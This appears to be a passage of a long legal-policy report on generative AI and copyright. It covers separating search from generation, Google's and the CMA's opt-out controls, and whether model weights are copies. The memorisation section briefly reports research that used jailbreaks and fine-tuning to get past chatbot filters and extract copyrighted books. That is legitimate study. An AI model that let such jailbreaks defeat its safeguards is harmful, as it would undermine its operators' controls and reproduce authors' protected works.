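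Supporters of judging each case separately accept this drawback because a fixed line would misclassify some systems. They would put the burden of proof on the copier. According to LawNext's *Film Studios, News Media and Even Competitor LexisNexis* (2025), a group of copyright professors told the Third Circuit that fair use depends on substitution and that ROSS had to justify its copying. That is the formal rule in the United States. In practice, Meta won its case after offering some evidence on sales, while the authors suing it offered none on dilution.

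Rightholders differ greatly in their ability to collect such evidence. Thomson Reuters could point to a named competitor, its advertisements and the customers who had switched. An illustrator who loses commissions usually doesn't know which model a former client now uses, or whether it was trained on the illustrator's drawings. Expert studies of sales cost far more than most illustrators could recover. Under American law, authors of American works must also register them before suing, and generally cannot claim fixed damages or legal fees for infringement that began before registration.

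Authors can share the cost of a lawsuit by suing as a group. The Anthropic settlement paid about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books, but that claim relied on the company's downloads from pirate sites, which left records, and the authors did not have to prove lost sales. A group claim based on dilution would be harder to run, because a well-known novelist, a beginner and the writer of a car manual would each have lost a different amount, and some would have lost nothing.

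## Whether search and generation can be separated in practice

A separate rule for generative training needs a way to tell generative systems from search engines. That was easy when a search engine kept an index and showed links. Google now fetches a page once, uses language models to help rank it, and may also use a model to write an answer from it that appears above the links. Lawmakers could try to distinguish between models, products, or the crawls that supply them.

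### Ranking models that can write

Search and generative models would be separate if the owner of a ranking model could not turn it into a text generator without copying the works again. Otherwise, a developer could train a model under a lenient rule for search and then sell a generator built from it, which is the "whitewashing" that Stober and Dornis warn about.

In October 2019 Google began using BERT, a language model its researchers had published a year earlier, to help rank search results. BERT learns by filling gaps. The training program hides about 15% of the tokens in a passage, and the network predicts them from the words on both sides. Given "the ___ sat on the mat", a model trained only on the earlier sentences about the cat and the dog would answer "cat". Engineers then train the network further on queries and documents until it can score how well they match. BERT's published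 version learned from English Wikipedia and about 11,000 books by unpublished authors, so a model that people use to rank web pages may have started by predicting the words of novels. (Google may have used other text for the version in its search engine.)

In *BERT has a Mouth, and It Must Speak* (2019), Alex Wang and Kyunghyun Cho generated text with BERT, a model that was not designed for this. They started with a row of blanks, picked a position, and had BERT propose a word that fitted the others. They repeated this many times, including on words already filled in. The sentences were more varied than those of a left-to-right language model of the time, but slightly lower in quality. Cho later corrected part of the paper's mathematics, but the procedure does produce text. Wang and Cho used BERT with its word-prediction layer. A company that had kept only a ranking version, without that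 layer, would need to do some further training to generate text with it.

Classifiers can also become generators, though with more work. An image classifier computes a score f(x, y) for each label y that it might give an image x, and turns the scores into probabilities:

P(y | x) = exp f(x, y) ÷ [the sum of exp f(x, y′) over all labels y′]

Grathwohl and colleagues, in *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019), used the sum on the right to measure how probable the image itself is, up to a constant. A program can use this measure to generate pictures by starting with random noise and repeatedly changing the pixels in the direction that makes the image more probable, with a little randomness added.

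This works badly on an ordinary classifier. If two labels have scores of 2 and 1, the formula gives them probabilities of 73% and 27%. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same percentages, but the sum is about 22,000 times larger. Ordinary training rewards only the right label, so it puts almost no constraint on the probability the model assigns to an image. Grathwohl and colleagues had to train their network both to label images and to generate them. It then labelled about 93% of a standard set of small photographs correctly and could also produce recognisable new ones. The owner of an ordinary classifier would need to go back to the images to do the same, so by the test above such a classifier is fairly separate from a generator. BERT is much less separate, because it was trained to predict words before it was trained to rank.

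Since then developers have started building ranking models out of generative ones. In *Qwen3 Embedding* (2025), Zhang and colleagues at the Chinese company Alibaba describe a ranking model made from their general-purpose language model. It receives a query and a document, together with an instruction to judge whether the document meets the request, and the score is

P("yes") ÷ [P("yes") + P("no")]

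If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2, the document scores 0.75, which is 0.6 divided by the sum of the two. A chatbot computes the same kind of probabilities to choose the first word of its answer, but this system stops before generating any text.

In generative retrieval, a language model answers a query by writing out a document's identifier, token by token, instead of looking words up in an index. Google researchers showed in 2022 that a model could learn to search a collection this way. *PLUM* (He et al., 2025) applied the idea to YouTube recommendations and found that it retrieved videos better than a heavily tuned production system. The model technically generates text, but the user sees only a list of existing videos. Its legal classification would therefore depend on whether a statute used mechanism or output as the test.

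Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) wanted website owners to be able to keep their pages out of the fine-tuning (further training for a particular job) of models that write answers in Google Search. Google objected in 2026 that it could use the same models for ranking, so excluding a page might make Google worse at judging that page's relevance, according to the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026). Newspaper publishers replied that Google's generative and ranking systems were already distinct and could stay that way without much technical trouble.

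The CMA expected little loss of quality, though it kept part of its reasoning confidential. Google then confirmed that it could stop adding withdrawn pages to the fine-tuning of models it uses exclusively to write answers in Search, but it could not remove pages it had already added. That assurance would not cover a model that both ranks pages and writes answers. The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, which contains the binding text, covers "the models used to generate responses" without requiring exclusive use, so on its wording it should include a shared model.

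### Recovering text from embeddings

Search indexes have also become more like generators. Many search systems now store an embedding of each passage, so that they can match meanings as well as words. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), Morris and colleagues trained a model to turn embeddings back into text. The model guesses the text, computes the guess's embedding, compares it with the original embedding and corrects the guess, for up to 50 rounds. It exactly recovered 92% of 32-token passages (roughly 24 English words each).

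Recovery was much worse for passages of 128 tokens, and the method needs access to the model that made the embeddings. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) presents a method that does not require training a new inverter for each embedding model, though it recovers the meaning of a text better than its exact words.

These experiments count against any rule that treats an index as harmless because it holds only numbers. They change less for search engines, because a positional index already contained the full text. American courts accepted that because searchers saw so little of the text. Many RAG databases also store each passage next to its embedding, so their users can get the text without inverting the embedding.

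### One page of results, several systems

If search and generation were separated at the product level, a page could appear among the search links without a model using it to generate text, and its owner could opt out of generation without losing the link.

Google's search page now combines search and generation. AI Overviews are summaries that appear with the ordinary results, and AI Mode is a conversational version of the search engine. Google produces the summaries by retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) from its own index. It calls the retrieval step "grounding", a word the CJEU press release on Like Company's case uses interchangeably with RAG.

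The case shows how easily lawyers can confuse these systems. In its request to the Court of Justice, the Hungarian court described both Google Search and Gemini as names of Google's generative chatbots, and said that Gemini works in a similar way to a search engine. In a comment published in May 2026, the European Copyright Society called the request "factually murky" because it conflated "chatbot", "large language model" and "search engine". The Society also complained that the request confused the press publishers' right with authors' copyright, and questions about training with questions about answers.

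The differences between a language model, a chatbot and a search engine have legal consequences. The copying behind a language model happens before anyone asks it a question, whereas a chatbot may copy an article when a user asks one. A search engine may contain either. The European Copyright Society stressed that the documents a system retrieves do not generally become part of the model's learning. An answer that closely follows a news article therefore does not prove that the developer trained on it. The Society feared that a rash ruling on an ambiguous description could push Europe towards licensed AI services run by foreign multinationals, without securing creators' consent or a fair share of the money for them.

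Some of the confusion between search and generation comes from the products. According to Digital Policy Alert, Like Company alleged at the March 2026 hearing that Google Search, Gemini, AI Overviews and AI Mode had all used its articles unlawfully. A publisher that sees its story in an answer cannot tell which model produced the answer, or whether the text came from the search index or the model's weights.

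Guadamuz, who followed the hearing, wrote on TechnoLlama that Szpunar at one point kept using "training", "grounding" and "RAG" interchangeably. Guadamuz found this understandable but worrying, because each needs a separate analysis.

The mix-up mattered in practice because Szpunar had asked which country's law should apply. He suggested looking at the whole chain of acts behind an infringement, as the Court had done in Acacia, a case about design rights. Google's lawyers replied that copyright consists of separate rights, and that reproducing a book and distributing the copies are different acts. Under Google's approach, Hungarian law might cover an answer that a Hungarian reader sees, but not training that took place elsewhere. If a court treated the chain as one act and looked for the place of damage, it could apply Hungarian law to the training as well as the answer.

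In his November opinion, Szpunar avoided the earlier confusion. He distinguished training from chatbot answers and classed RAG, but not training, as an "online use" of press publications. He also thought that whether the technical copies made during retrieval need permission depends on the circumstances. A judge with time and good advice can evidently distinguish these operations, even when one results page involves all of them.

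#### A switch for AI answers

Google now offers site owners a way to separate search from generation. In January 2026, Google's *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* said that the company was exploring an opt-out but warned against breaking Search in a way that made it fragmented or confusing. In June, Google began testing an opt-out setting in Search Console, the service where site owners manage how Google treats their pages. Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* reports that Google promised to respect the choice from 17 June, and that opted-out pages should drop out of AI answers within about a week, though stored copies can delay this.

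The setting lets owners include or exclude each site they have registered, and sites are included by default, according to PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews*. Excluding a site removes its pages from AI Overviews, AI Mode and similar features in Discover, Google's feed of suggested reading. The site also loses its links in those features and any visitors they bring. In *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, Google promises not to use the choice to rank pages elsewhere in Search.

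Google's setting that lets sites opt out of AI answers is good evidence that a search engine can keep a page in its index and out of a generator's prompt. This contradicts Google's statement to the CMA that Search is an integrated product and more than a collection of separable features. But the separation is incomplete. Google sometimes shows Top Stories, its box of news links, inside an AI Overview, so a news site that opts out of AI answers may lose some of those links too. Google warns on its help page that AI answers may still contain similar material from other sites. It also says that it may go on using the site's content to help its systems understand the language of queries and web pages, and that the setting does not affect AI training.

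### One crawl, several uses

Separate crawls would let a site owner provide pages for one purpose, refuse them for another, and check whether the crawler's operator had complied.

The main tool is robots.txt, a file at a fixed address on each site. It contains groups of rules, each of which names a crawler and lists the parts of the site that it is allowed or disallowed to visit. Crawler operators can ignore these rules, because the file cannot block downloads. The system also depends on each crawler having one purpose, and most of Google's crawling serves many. Google's *Changelog* for its crawler documentation explains that Shopping, News, Gemini, AdSense and other products share crawling infrastructure.

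Google's *An update on web publisher controls* introduced Google-Extended in 2023, which has no crawler of its own. Google's ordinary crawlers fetch the page, and the Google-Extended entry in robots.txt controls what Google may do with the page afterwards. An example in Google's documentation disallows a site's whole archive except for one section, "/archive/1Q84".

Google-Extended covers the training of future Gemini models for Google's chatbot and developer services, and grounding in those products. For a long time it did not apply to generative features within Search. This became public in May 2025, at Judge Amit Mehta's hearing in Washington on remedies for Google's illegal search monopoly. Eli Collins, a vice president at Google DeepMind, confirmed under questioning that once the search division had a Gemini model, it could train the model for search on pages whose owners had opted out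 of AI training. An internal document showed that honouring the opt-outs had removed 80 billion of the 160 billion tokens in one dataset, which gave Google a strong incentive to keep the opt-out narrow.

At the time, a publisher who wanted to avoid this had to block Google's search crawler and so drop out of the search results. The Justice Department had asked for an opt-out that would cover AI and let publishers stay in Search, but Judge Mehta declined to order it in September 2025.

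#### A shared vocabulary

Separate preferences for each company and purpose soon become unmanageable, so the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group on AI preferences in 2025. The group's drafts that year included one category for training foundation models (large general-purpose models) and another for search. The search category covered uses that direct people to the content's source, including titles and excerpts that help them choose between results, but not summaries. Because the drafters defined search by what the user receives, a system that uses a language model could still count as search.

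The standard was still under discussion in November 2026, and its drafters do not expect it to bind anyone. *AIPREF update* describes preferences as discretionary and says that overriding interests will sometimes justify a crawler's operator in ignoring them, so a site owner who wants to keep crawlers out needs some other means.

A crawler reads a site owner's preference when it visits, but somebody may use the stored page months later for a purpose the owner never considered. A 2026 report on an Internet Architecture Board workshop, published by the RFC Editor, calls this the "crawl time vs. inference time" problem, inference being the use of a trained model. Robots.txt is tied to the site's address, so copies stored elsewhere do not include it, and a developer who gets pages from Common Crawl never visits the site to read it.

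Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic said in October 2026 that they would support one common robots.txt entry for refusing AI training (Rijo, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*). Google plans to introduce it in 2027 and to keep Google-Extended as well, according to a Japanese media-industry article (久遠, 2026, *グーグル、AI学習拒否の共通シグナルをrobots.txtに2027年導入へ*). *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, a draft by one engineer, Kelley, shows how such a signal could work without new syntax. A site owner would write an ordinary group of rules but put the name of a purpose where the name of a crawler usually goes.

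*Google, Microsoft & OpenAI Plan To Honor Shared AI Training Opt-Out* (Southern, 2026) notes that the companies will not treat the opt-out alike. At Google, refusing training will also refuse grounding in Gemini, so a newspaper cannot let Gemini fetch and cite its articles without also letting it train on them. Microsoft will stop recognising its older opt-out tags on 1 March 2027, and sites that have not switched by then will lose their current protection.

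The organizations drawing up categories also disagree on what "search" means. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites and can block crawlers, sorted AI bots into Search, Agent and Training in July 2026. According to PPC Land's *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training*, the Search category covers collecting and indexing content to answer questions about it later. That definition is wide enough to include a database for RAG, which the IETF drafts would have put outside search as soon as the system wrote a summary. A publisher who allowed "search" under both schemes would have permitted different uses under each.

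| Control | What it refuses | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking Google's search crawler | Listing in Search, and AI answers that depend on it | Copies on other sites or in existing datasets |
| Google-Extended | Training of future Gemini models, and grounding in Google's chatbot and developer services | Links, and grounding of AI answers, in Search |
| Search Console setting | Use of pages as input to AI answers in Search | AI training, ordinary ranking, and Google's understanding of language |
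| Shared training entry, from 2027 | Training by the companies that support it, and at Google also grounding in Gemini | Ordinary listing in Search |

#### Separate crawlers

Many publishers asked the CMA to take the more drastic step of making Google run separate crawlers for search and generative AI. Publishers could then see in their server records which crawler had visited, and block one of them. A trade association pointed out that Microsoft and OpenAI already do something similar.

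Google called requiring a separate crawler an extreme structural remedy. The CMA accepted that it could work but judged it more costly than better controls. A second crawler covering the whole web would make extra visits to a vast number of sites, and the small costs to each would add up. Google already runs other crawlers, but together they made only about 8% of all web crawls in May 2025, compared with about 50% for its main one. The CMA also thought it could monitor controls about as easily as separate crawlers.

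The publishers have a point about trust, because they can check server records themselves. With a separate crawler, those records would show what a company collected and under which name, but not whether an engineer later passed pages from the search collection to the team that trains Gemini.

### Britain's requirement on Google

The most detailed attempt to enforce separation comes from competition law. In October 2025 the CMA gave Google "strategic market status" in general search, which lets the regulator set rules for its conduct there. The CMA imposed the publisher requirement on 3 June 2026, and most of it came into force on 3 December. The requirement runs until October 2030 unless the CMA changes or revokes it.

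The CMA requires Google to let publishers withhold pages collected for Search from both training and grounding, in Search's generative features and in Google's other generative products. Publishers can now do this for a directory, and from 3 March 2027 they must be able to do it page by page for AI answers in Search. Google had argued that page-level controls would need constant re-crawling, but the CMA had seen no evidence of that, and Google already offered similar controls for other purposes.

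Google may not penalise anyone for opting out, for instance by ranking their pages lower. It must also give publishers figures on how people engage with their content in AI answers, and take reasonable steps to credit sources clearly. A companion rule, described in the CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026), requires Google to rank results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in its AI features.

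The CMA's definitions avoid most of the difficulty of separating search models from generative ones because they classify a model by what it helps to produce, even if it was developed from a ranking model. They cover "generative AI-dependent features" of Google Search, such as AI Overviews and AI Mode, and the models that write the responses. The CMA also dropped a plan to make Google list every product, preferring a general description that would also cover new ones.

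The opt-out still has gaps. Google does not have to remove pages that it added to a model before their owner opted out. It may not avoid an opt-out by, for example, paying someone else to crawl the site, but it may use open-source datasets, even if they contain pages whose publishers have opted out. The CMA reasoned that these datasets are available to anyone. Publishers replied that the legality of some of them is unclear, and an article in Common Crawl could reach Gemini this way even if its publisher had opted out.

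Publishers also wanted separate controls for training, grounding and fine-tuning, but the CMA decided that one control was enough for Google's products outside Search. Google had argued that separate controls would let publishers free-ride by appearing in AI answers to gain visitors while refusing the training that makes those answers possible. A newspaper might make the same objection to Google, which wants to use its articles for both training and AI answers without paying.

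The requirement applies only to Google, and only to what it shows people in the UK. One think tank objected that Google would need a publisher's consent for grounding while other AI developers faced only ordinary copyright law. The CMA answered that its rule concerns Google's power in search and is separate from the British government's unfinished work on copyright. The CMA has not ordered Google to pay for content, but in correspondence published by Parliament it said that it was ready to address payment if the requirement failed to secure "a fair exchange of value".

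### How to check that separation works

Search and generation can be separated most clearly in the product, at the point where a system puts a page's text into the prompt of a model that will write an answer. This step either happens or it doesn't, so a program can log and block it, and a site owner who changes a setting can see the effect within days. Training has no equivalent, because developers cannot easily remove a page from finished weights. Separating links from written answers therefore helps with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) but does not resolve the larger dispute about training. For training, the nearest substitute is a record of which documents went into which model, and it would have to cover ranking models, since they may share weights with generators.

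A publisher could test at little expense whether search and generation are kept separate at the prompt stage. It might publish a page about an invented village fair, with a date and a prize that appear nowhere else, then keep the page in ordinary search but opt it out of AI answers. If the page still appears among the links and the AI answers never give the date, the control works for that page. An answer with the right date would show that the control had failed, unless another site had copied the page.

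The same test reveals much less about training, because a model can learn from a page and never repeat it. Finding the date in an answer would be evidence that the developer had used the page, but its absence would show very little, so a regulator has to inspect the records itself. The CMA can demand information and commission reports from outside experts. Several publishers wanted an independent audit at the start, but the CMA decided against one and will rely first on Google's own compliance reports.

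Finding out whether opting out of AI answers affects ranking requires an experiment. Once page-level controls arrive, a publisher with 2,000 similar articles could withdraw a random 1,000 from AI answers and compare how the two halves rank among the ordinary links. If both halves still average sixth place, opting out probably doesn't affect their ranking. If the withdrawn half drops to ninth, the control is affecting ranking, whether or not Google intended it to. Google-Extended also works on parts of a site, so a similar trial could test Google's warning that pages left out of fine-tuning may rank less accurately.

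Visitor numbers are a less reliable guide to whether separation works. An article might get 100 clicks a day before Google puts a summary above the links, and 60 afterwards. If the publisher opts out, Google may write the summary from a rival's article instead, and clicks may fall to 50. Opting out would then have left the publisher worse off, even though the separation worked and Google no longer used its text.

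The CMA's indicators include how many publishers use the controls, how many visitors they get, and whether they sign deals with Google. If few publishers opt out, they may be content with AI answers, or they may be afraid to opt out. The CMA also plans to collect evidence directly from publishers about what stops them using the controls, which should help to distinguish these explanations.

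## Whether a trained model is a copy, a derivative work or a set of statistics

After training, a developer can delete the dataset and keep only the weights. The developer copies the weights to its servers, and some developers publish them for anyone to download. If the weights contain a copy of a novel, every download copies the novel again. If they are a derivative work, the novelist has a claim only if they carry over the novel's protected expression. If they are just statistics about the novel, the novelist has no claim to them, though the copies made during training may still infringe.

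### What follows from each classification

Under the US Copyright Act, a "fixed" copy counts if people can reproduce the work from it, even if nobody does. Lemley and Cooper (2026) point out in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that a copy inside a model would therefore infringe even if the model never output the work, unless a defence applied. The model would only need to hold a protected passage, not the whole work.

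Treating a model as a copy would be hardest on developers who publish their weights. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their main models on servers they control, whereas everyone who downloads one of Meta's Llama models makes another copy of whatever is in it. Lemley and Cooper see no good policy reason to expose open models to more liability, but think a strict reading of the statute does so. Courts can order the destruction of infringing copies, and the *New York Times* has asked for this in its case against OpenAI and Microsoft. Removing a single work from a model is very difficult and may be impossible, because even the people who built the model usually can't tell which weights hold the work.

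A developer whose model contains a copy could still win an infringement suit. Fair use might excuse the copy in the weights for the same reasons it excused the training copies, although the weights are a commercial product and the dataset usually isn't. Courts also disregard trivial copying, and Lemley and Cooper suggest extending this rule to text that users cannot practically get out of the model.

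A derivative work is a new work based on an existing one, such as a translation or a film of a novel. Several American plaintiffs have argued that a model is a derivative work of everything its developer trained it on. Courts have generally rejected this argument, because a derivative work must be substantially similar to the original's protected expression. The judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* called the claim "nonsensical". In May 2026 a federal judge in New York dismissed the related claim that a model's outputs were derivative works merely because the developer had trained it on the plaintiffs' works.

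*Micro Star v. FormGen* (1998) gives authors a better argument. Micro Star sold files that added new levels to another company's video game. The files contained none of the game's pictures, only instructions for which pictures to show and where, but the Ninth Circuit held that they infringed. Weights might likewise be instructions for producing a novel. However, Micro Star's files pointed to pictures stored in the game, and a language model has no such separate store. Its weights could only produce the novel if they contained the novel's text, in which case they would be a copy anyway.

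Calling the weights statistics does not settle the question either. The term fairly describes how a developer makes them, but enough statistics about a text can determine the text, as the example of the two sentences showed.

### Munich and London

GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over song lyrics that ChatGPT had reproduced. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in GEMA's favour. According to Okoń's *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law*, the court held that lyrics memorised in a model's weights are a reproduction under the EU's 2001 copyright directive. It also held that ChatGPT infringed again when it gave the lyrics to users.

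The directive covers copying by any means and in any form, so the court found it irrelevant that the lyrics existed in the model only as probabilities. *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on the IPKat blog, objects that the court treated the mere possibility of reconstructing a work as a copy of it. That criticism is a little unfair, because ChatGPT had actually produced the lyrics in answer to simple prompts.

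The court accepted that the exceptions for text and data mining (TDM) can cover building a training corpus, but not that they cover lyrics that remain in the finished model. The text of the commercial exception gives the distinction some support, because it lets a miner keep copies only as long as the mining requires, and a company may offer a model for years. A court could therefore agree that training is generally lawful in Europe and still hold that a particular model contains an unlawful copy of a particular song. OpenAI's appeal was pending in 2026.

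A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court of England and Wales reached the opposite result in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. Getty, a picture agency, had dropped its claim about the training of the image generator Stable Diffusion because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. It argued instead that Stability had brought an "infringing copy" into the country by offering the model's weights there. Getty said the weights were an infringing copy because making them had involved copying, even if no photographs remained in them.

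The judge disagreed, finding that the weights did not store the photographs and never had. Lemley and Cooper quote the judgment's explanation that the weights "do not directly store the pixel values" of the training images, and that any one image has little effect on them. The model's size supports this as a general description. Stability's former chief executive said that the company had compressed two billion images into a file of two to four gigabytes. That is one or two bytes per image, enough for a letter or two of plain text.

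But one or two bytes per picture is an average, so a file of that size could hold a few pictures well and most of them not at all. Researchers have extracted some training images from Stable Diffusion. Getty's evidence was weaker. According to Haviv and colleagues, Getty got the generator to produce its trademark by imitating the exact wording of real Getty captions. Getty marks a great many pictures the same way, so the trademark's appearance shows that the model learned something repeated very often, but it is little evidence about any single photograph.

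The two rulings therefore conflict less than their outcomes suggest. The Munich judges saw identifiable lyrics that the model had output, while the London judge heard an argument about how the weights were made. *Getty* did not answer the question an English court would face if a whole photograph were recovered from a model. The High Court gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy".

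Whether model weights are copies matters to any country that wants to regulate training. Britain has no general exception for commercial data mining, but its courts can apply that rule only to copying that happens in Britain. If a developer trains a model abroad and then brings the weights into Britain to sell, the rightholder has a claim there if the weights are copies, but not otherwise.

| Proceeding | Question about the model | Answer | Status |
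|---|---|---|---|
| GEMA v. OpenAI, Munich | Do weights that can return song lyrics reproduce them? | Yes, in any form that allows the lyrics to come back | Under appeal |
| Getty v. Stability AI, London | Are weights an infringing copy if making them involved copying? | No, because they do not store the images | Permission to appeal granted |
| Kadrey v. Meta and similar US cases | Is a model a derivative work of all its training data? | No, not without similar protected expression | No US court has decided whether a model is a copy |

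In 2024, the Delhi High Court took up the Indian news agency ANI's lawsuit against OpenAI and framed questions about OpenAI's storage of ANI's news for training and its use of that news in answers. The court can answer both without deciding what the model's weights contain.

In the *Like Company* case, Szpunar discussed "the trained model in itself" under a separate heading from the stages that precede it. Both headings are in the part of his opinion about training. He advised the Court of Justice not to decide the training questions, and he gave some of his views on them only provisionally. The Court's press release does not mention the weights. Unless the Court decides those questions anyway, its judgment will probably leave the disagreement with the Munich court to the German appeal courts and later references.

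### Recovering books from Llama

Experiments can partly answer whether a model contains a work. Nobody can find a chapter by inspecting the weights, so researchers prompt the model to continue a passage from a book and compare its output with the original.

How much memorised text a model outputs depends on the rule that turns its probabilities into text. Ordinary chatbots draw each token at random in proportion to its probability. Greedy decoding takes the most likely next token. Beam search extends several partial texts at once and returns the most likely complete one it finds. Suppose a model gives one first word a probability of 0.6, but ten equally likely words can follow it, so each pair has a probability of 0.06. Another first word has a probability of 0.4, and one word follows it nine times in ten, so that pair has a probability of 0.36. Greedy decoding starts with the more likely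 first word and misses the most likely pair, which beam search finds. Early studies mostly used greedy decoding and so missed a good deal of memorised text.

In 2025 a team that included Cooper and Lemley tested models with published weights on books from Books3, a collection of roughly 200,000 pirated ebooks that Meta used to train Llama. They gave each model 50 tokens of a book and computed the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the 50 correct tokens, so it falls quickly as they decrease. If each correct token has a probability of 99.9%, the whole passage has a probability of about 95%. At 87% per token, it is about 0.1%.

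With Llama 3.1 70B, the probability was above 95% in all parts of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The researchers then gave the model a short snippet from the opening of the book and used beam search to generate the rest. It produced nearly all 304 pages, with a 99.2% match to the original text. Most of the differences were in formatting, or in spelling because the reference copy was the British edition. The same method produced hundreds of pages of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* almost word for word from its first sentence. Beam search is deterministic, so the same prompt gives the same text each time.

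The same procedure failed on *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff against Meta. Llama's training data included the book, and the model produced the hero's name without being given it, but it wrote a different story.

The researchers checked whether a model could produce these passages just by being good at English. They measured how likely it was to produce passages from comparable books it had never seen, such as sequels published after its training, and found probabilities between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻¹⁶. A one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a passage is therefore very strong evidence that the model memorised it, even though most attempts to extract it will fail.

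#### Commercial chatbots

Companies that sell access to a chatbot can add filters to stop it repeating its training data. In January 2026, Ahmed and colleagues reported that they had extracted large amounts of text from copyrighted books from four commercial systems despite these filters. They had to use jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but not with Gemini 2.5 Pro or Grok 3.

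Further training can also expose text that a model does not otherwise output. A March 2026 study found that fine-tuning models on some books let researchers extract other copyrighted books from the original training data. A filter or refusal is therefore poor evidence that the weights do not contain a work.

#### Why the amount varies

The best-understood cause of memorization is repetition in the training data, which Sag had warned about. Fans and reviewers quote *Harry Potter* all over the web, which probably helps to explain why Llama retained it and not *Sandman Slim*.

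Larger models generally memorise more than smaller ones, and memorisation also differs between versions. The researchers did not find the same level of memorisation of these books in Meta's earlier models, Llama 1 65B and Llama 2 70B. Results also depend on the test, because one that requires exact matches counts a changed comma as a failure. Published estimates of the share of training data that language models memorise range from 0.1% to 10%, but each is an average for particular models, data and methods, so it gives almost no information about any one author's book.

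A court also cannot easily determine this for every book. The team used more than a year of GPU time to test some 200 books, about 0.1% of Books3, which is itself a small part of Llama's training data.

### How easy extraction has to be

Lemley and Cooper think the US statute cannot answer the question by its plain words. It defines "fixed" by reference to a copy made "by or under the authority of the author", so read literally, an unauthorised copy is not a copy at all. Courts have sensibly ignored this. The two authors look instead at how courts have treated machines that store works in unfamiliar forms, and predict that a model will count as a copy of a work only if someone can get the work out with relatively little effort. (By July 2026 Lemley was no longer representing any AI developer.)

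Llama 3.1 70B is easy to classify as containing a copy of *Harry Potter*, because its weights hold something close to instructions for printing the book, much as a compressed music file holds instructions for playing a song. The model is also easy to classify as not containing a copy of *Sandman Slim*, though a better method of extracting text could change that conclusion.

Between them are works that appear only once in hundreds or thousands of attempts. If a passage has a probability of one in a thousand, a thousand random attempts have about a 63% chance of producing it at least once. Lemley and Cooper describe the model as a huge tree that branches at each token. It would be strange to say that all the branches already exist inside it as texts, because there are more of them than atoms in the observable universe. Microsoft Word can produce every novel, but nobody thinks it contains them,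 because the user has to type them in. On this view, the model creates the rare passage when it writes it, and the weights hold the ingredients but no copy.

The authors acknowledge this weakness. The other 999 attempts may each yield a text with a probability of one in a hundred million, which leaves the memorised passage far more probable than any of them. If no other text comes close to one in a thousand, beam search will return the passage at the first attempt. Many works that looked hard to extract by random sampling are therefore easy to extract with beam search, and the middle group shrinks.

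Under this test, a developer could publish weights that lawyers consider non-infringing. Two years later, a researcher could turn the same unchanged weights into an infringing copy by inventing a better way to search them. Lemley and Cooper accept that the answer will vary with "the state of the art of extraction research" but dislike this result. They would prefer Congress to delete the word "reproduced" from the definition, so that only copies that reach people count. The Copyright Office takes the simpler view that the weights are fixed and so is anything in them, but Lemley and Cooper say no case supports this.

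### Memorisation and copying

Haviv and colleagues argue that even successful extraction does not prove that the model is a copy, partly because of the method used. Researchers usually know the book already and prompt the model with passages from it. Extracting *The Great Gatsby* this way shows that the weights hold information about the novel, but the prompts also supply some of the information.

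Some writers compare a trained model to an encrypted PDF for which nobody has the key. The file holds as much information as the readable version, but arguably isn't a copy, because courts have considered whether people can retrieve the work. Similarly, scientists can partly reconstruct a picture from a brain scan of someone looking at it, and nobody concludes that the brain contains a copy of the picture.

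Lemley and Cooper reply that the brain scan needs a second system, trained on other pictures, to fill in the image, while a language model produces the book's text without one. The prompt affects whether the text comes out, but 304 pages of text could not have come from it.

A reasonable way to judge this dispute is to compare the length of the prompt with the length of the output. In the standard test, a researcher enters 50 tokens and gets 50 back, so the prompt contributes substantially to the result, and extracting a whole novel may take hundreds of such prompts. For *Harry Potter*, the researchers entered part of one sentence and got the rest of the book. In the PDF comparison, that partial sentence is the key, and millions of readers know it.

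Haviv and colleagues make a stronger case about what extraction tests measure. Models often memorise copyright notices because the same wording, which nobody owns, appears in thousands of books. News reports and product photographs have only thin protection, against near-identical copying. A novel has thick protection, which can extend to its characters and plot structure, so a model's output may infringe without repeating a sentence. A count of matching 50-token passages therefore includes unprotected text and misses some infringing copying. Haviv and colleagues recommend assessing the risk of infringement from a system's output. Lemley and Cooper are sympathetic to this as policy but doubt that it is existing American law, which protects even unpublished letters.

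Haviv and colleagues also consider the user's part in extraction important, because American courts have declined to hold the owner of a machine directly liable merely because others copy with it. European judges may be less receptive to this argument. According to the CJEU's press release, Szpunar would hold a chatbot's provider responsible for infringing answers if they are inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against them. He was discussing news articles retrieved in response to a query, but a provider that knows its model outputs the text of novels is in a similar position.

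#### Patterns and fixed expression

In a study funded by Google, Bonadio, Guadamuz and several co-authors argue that weights are statistics. They say that training encodes patterns and does not fix anyone's expression, so the weights reproduce nothing. On his blog, TechnoLlama, Guadamuz compares training to reading a book in one country and reciting it in another. The recital may infringe, but it is a separate act from making the copy that the reader used.

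Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde*, a critique of the Munich ruling, distinguishes the trained model from the copies that developers make while preparing the data. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025) is less favourable to developers, arguing that training may involve reproduction under the 2001 directive.

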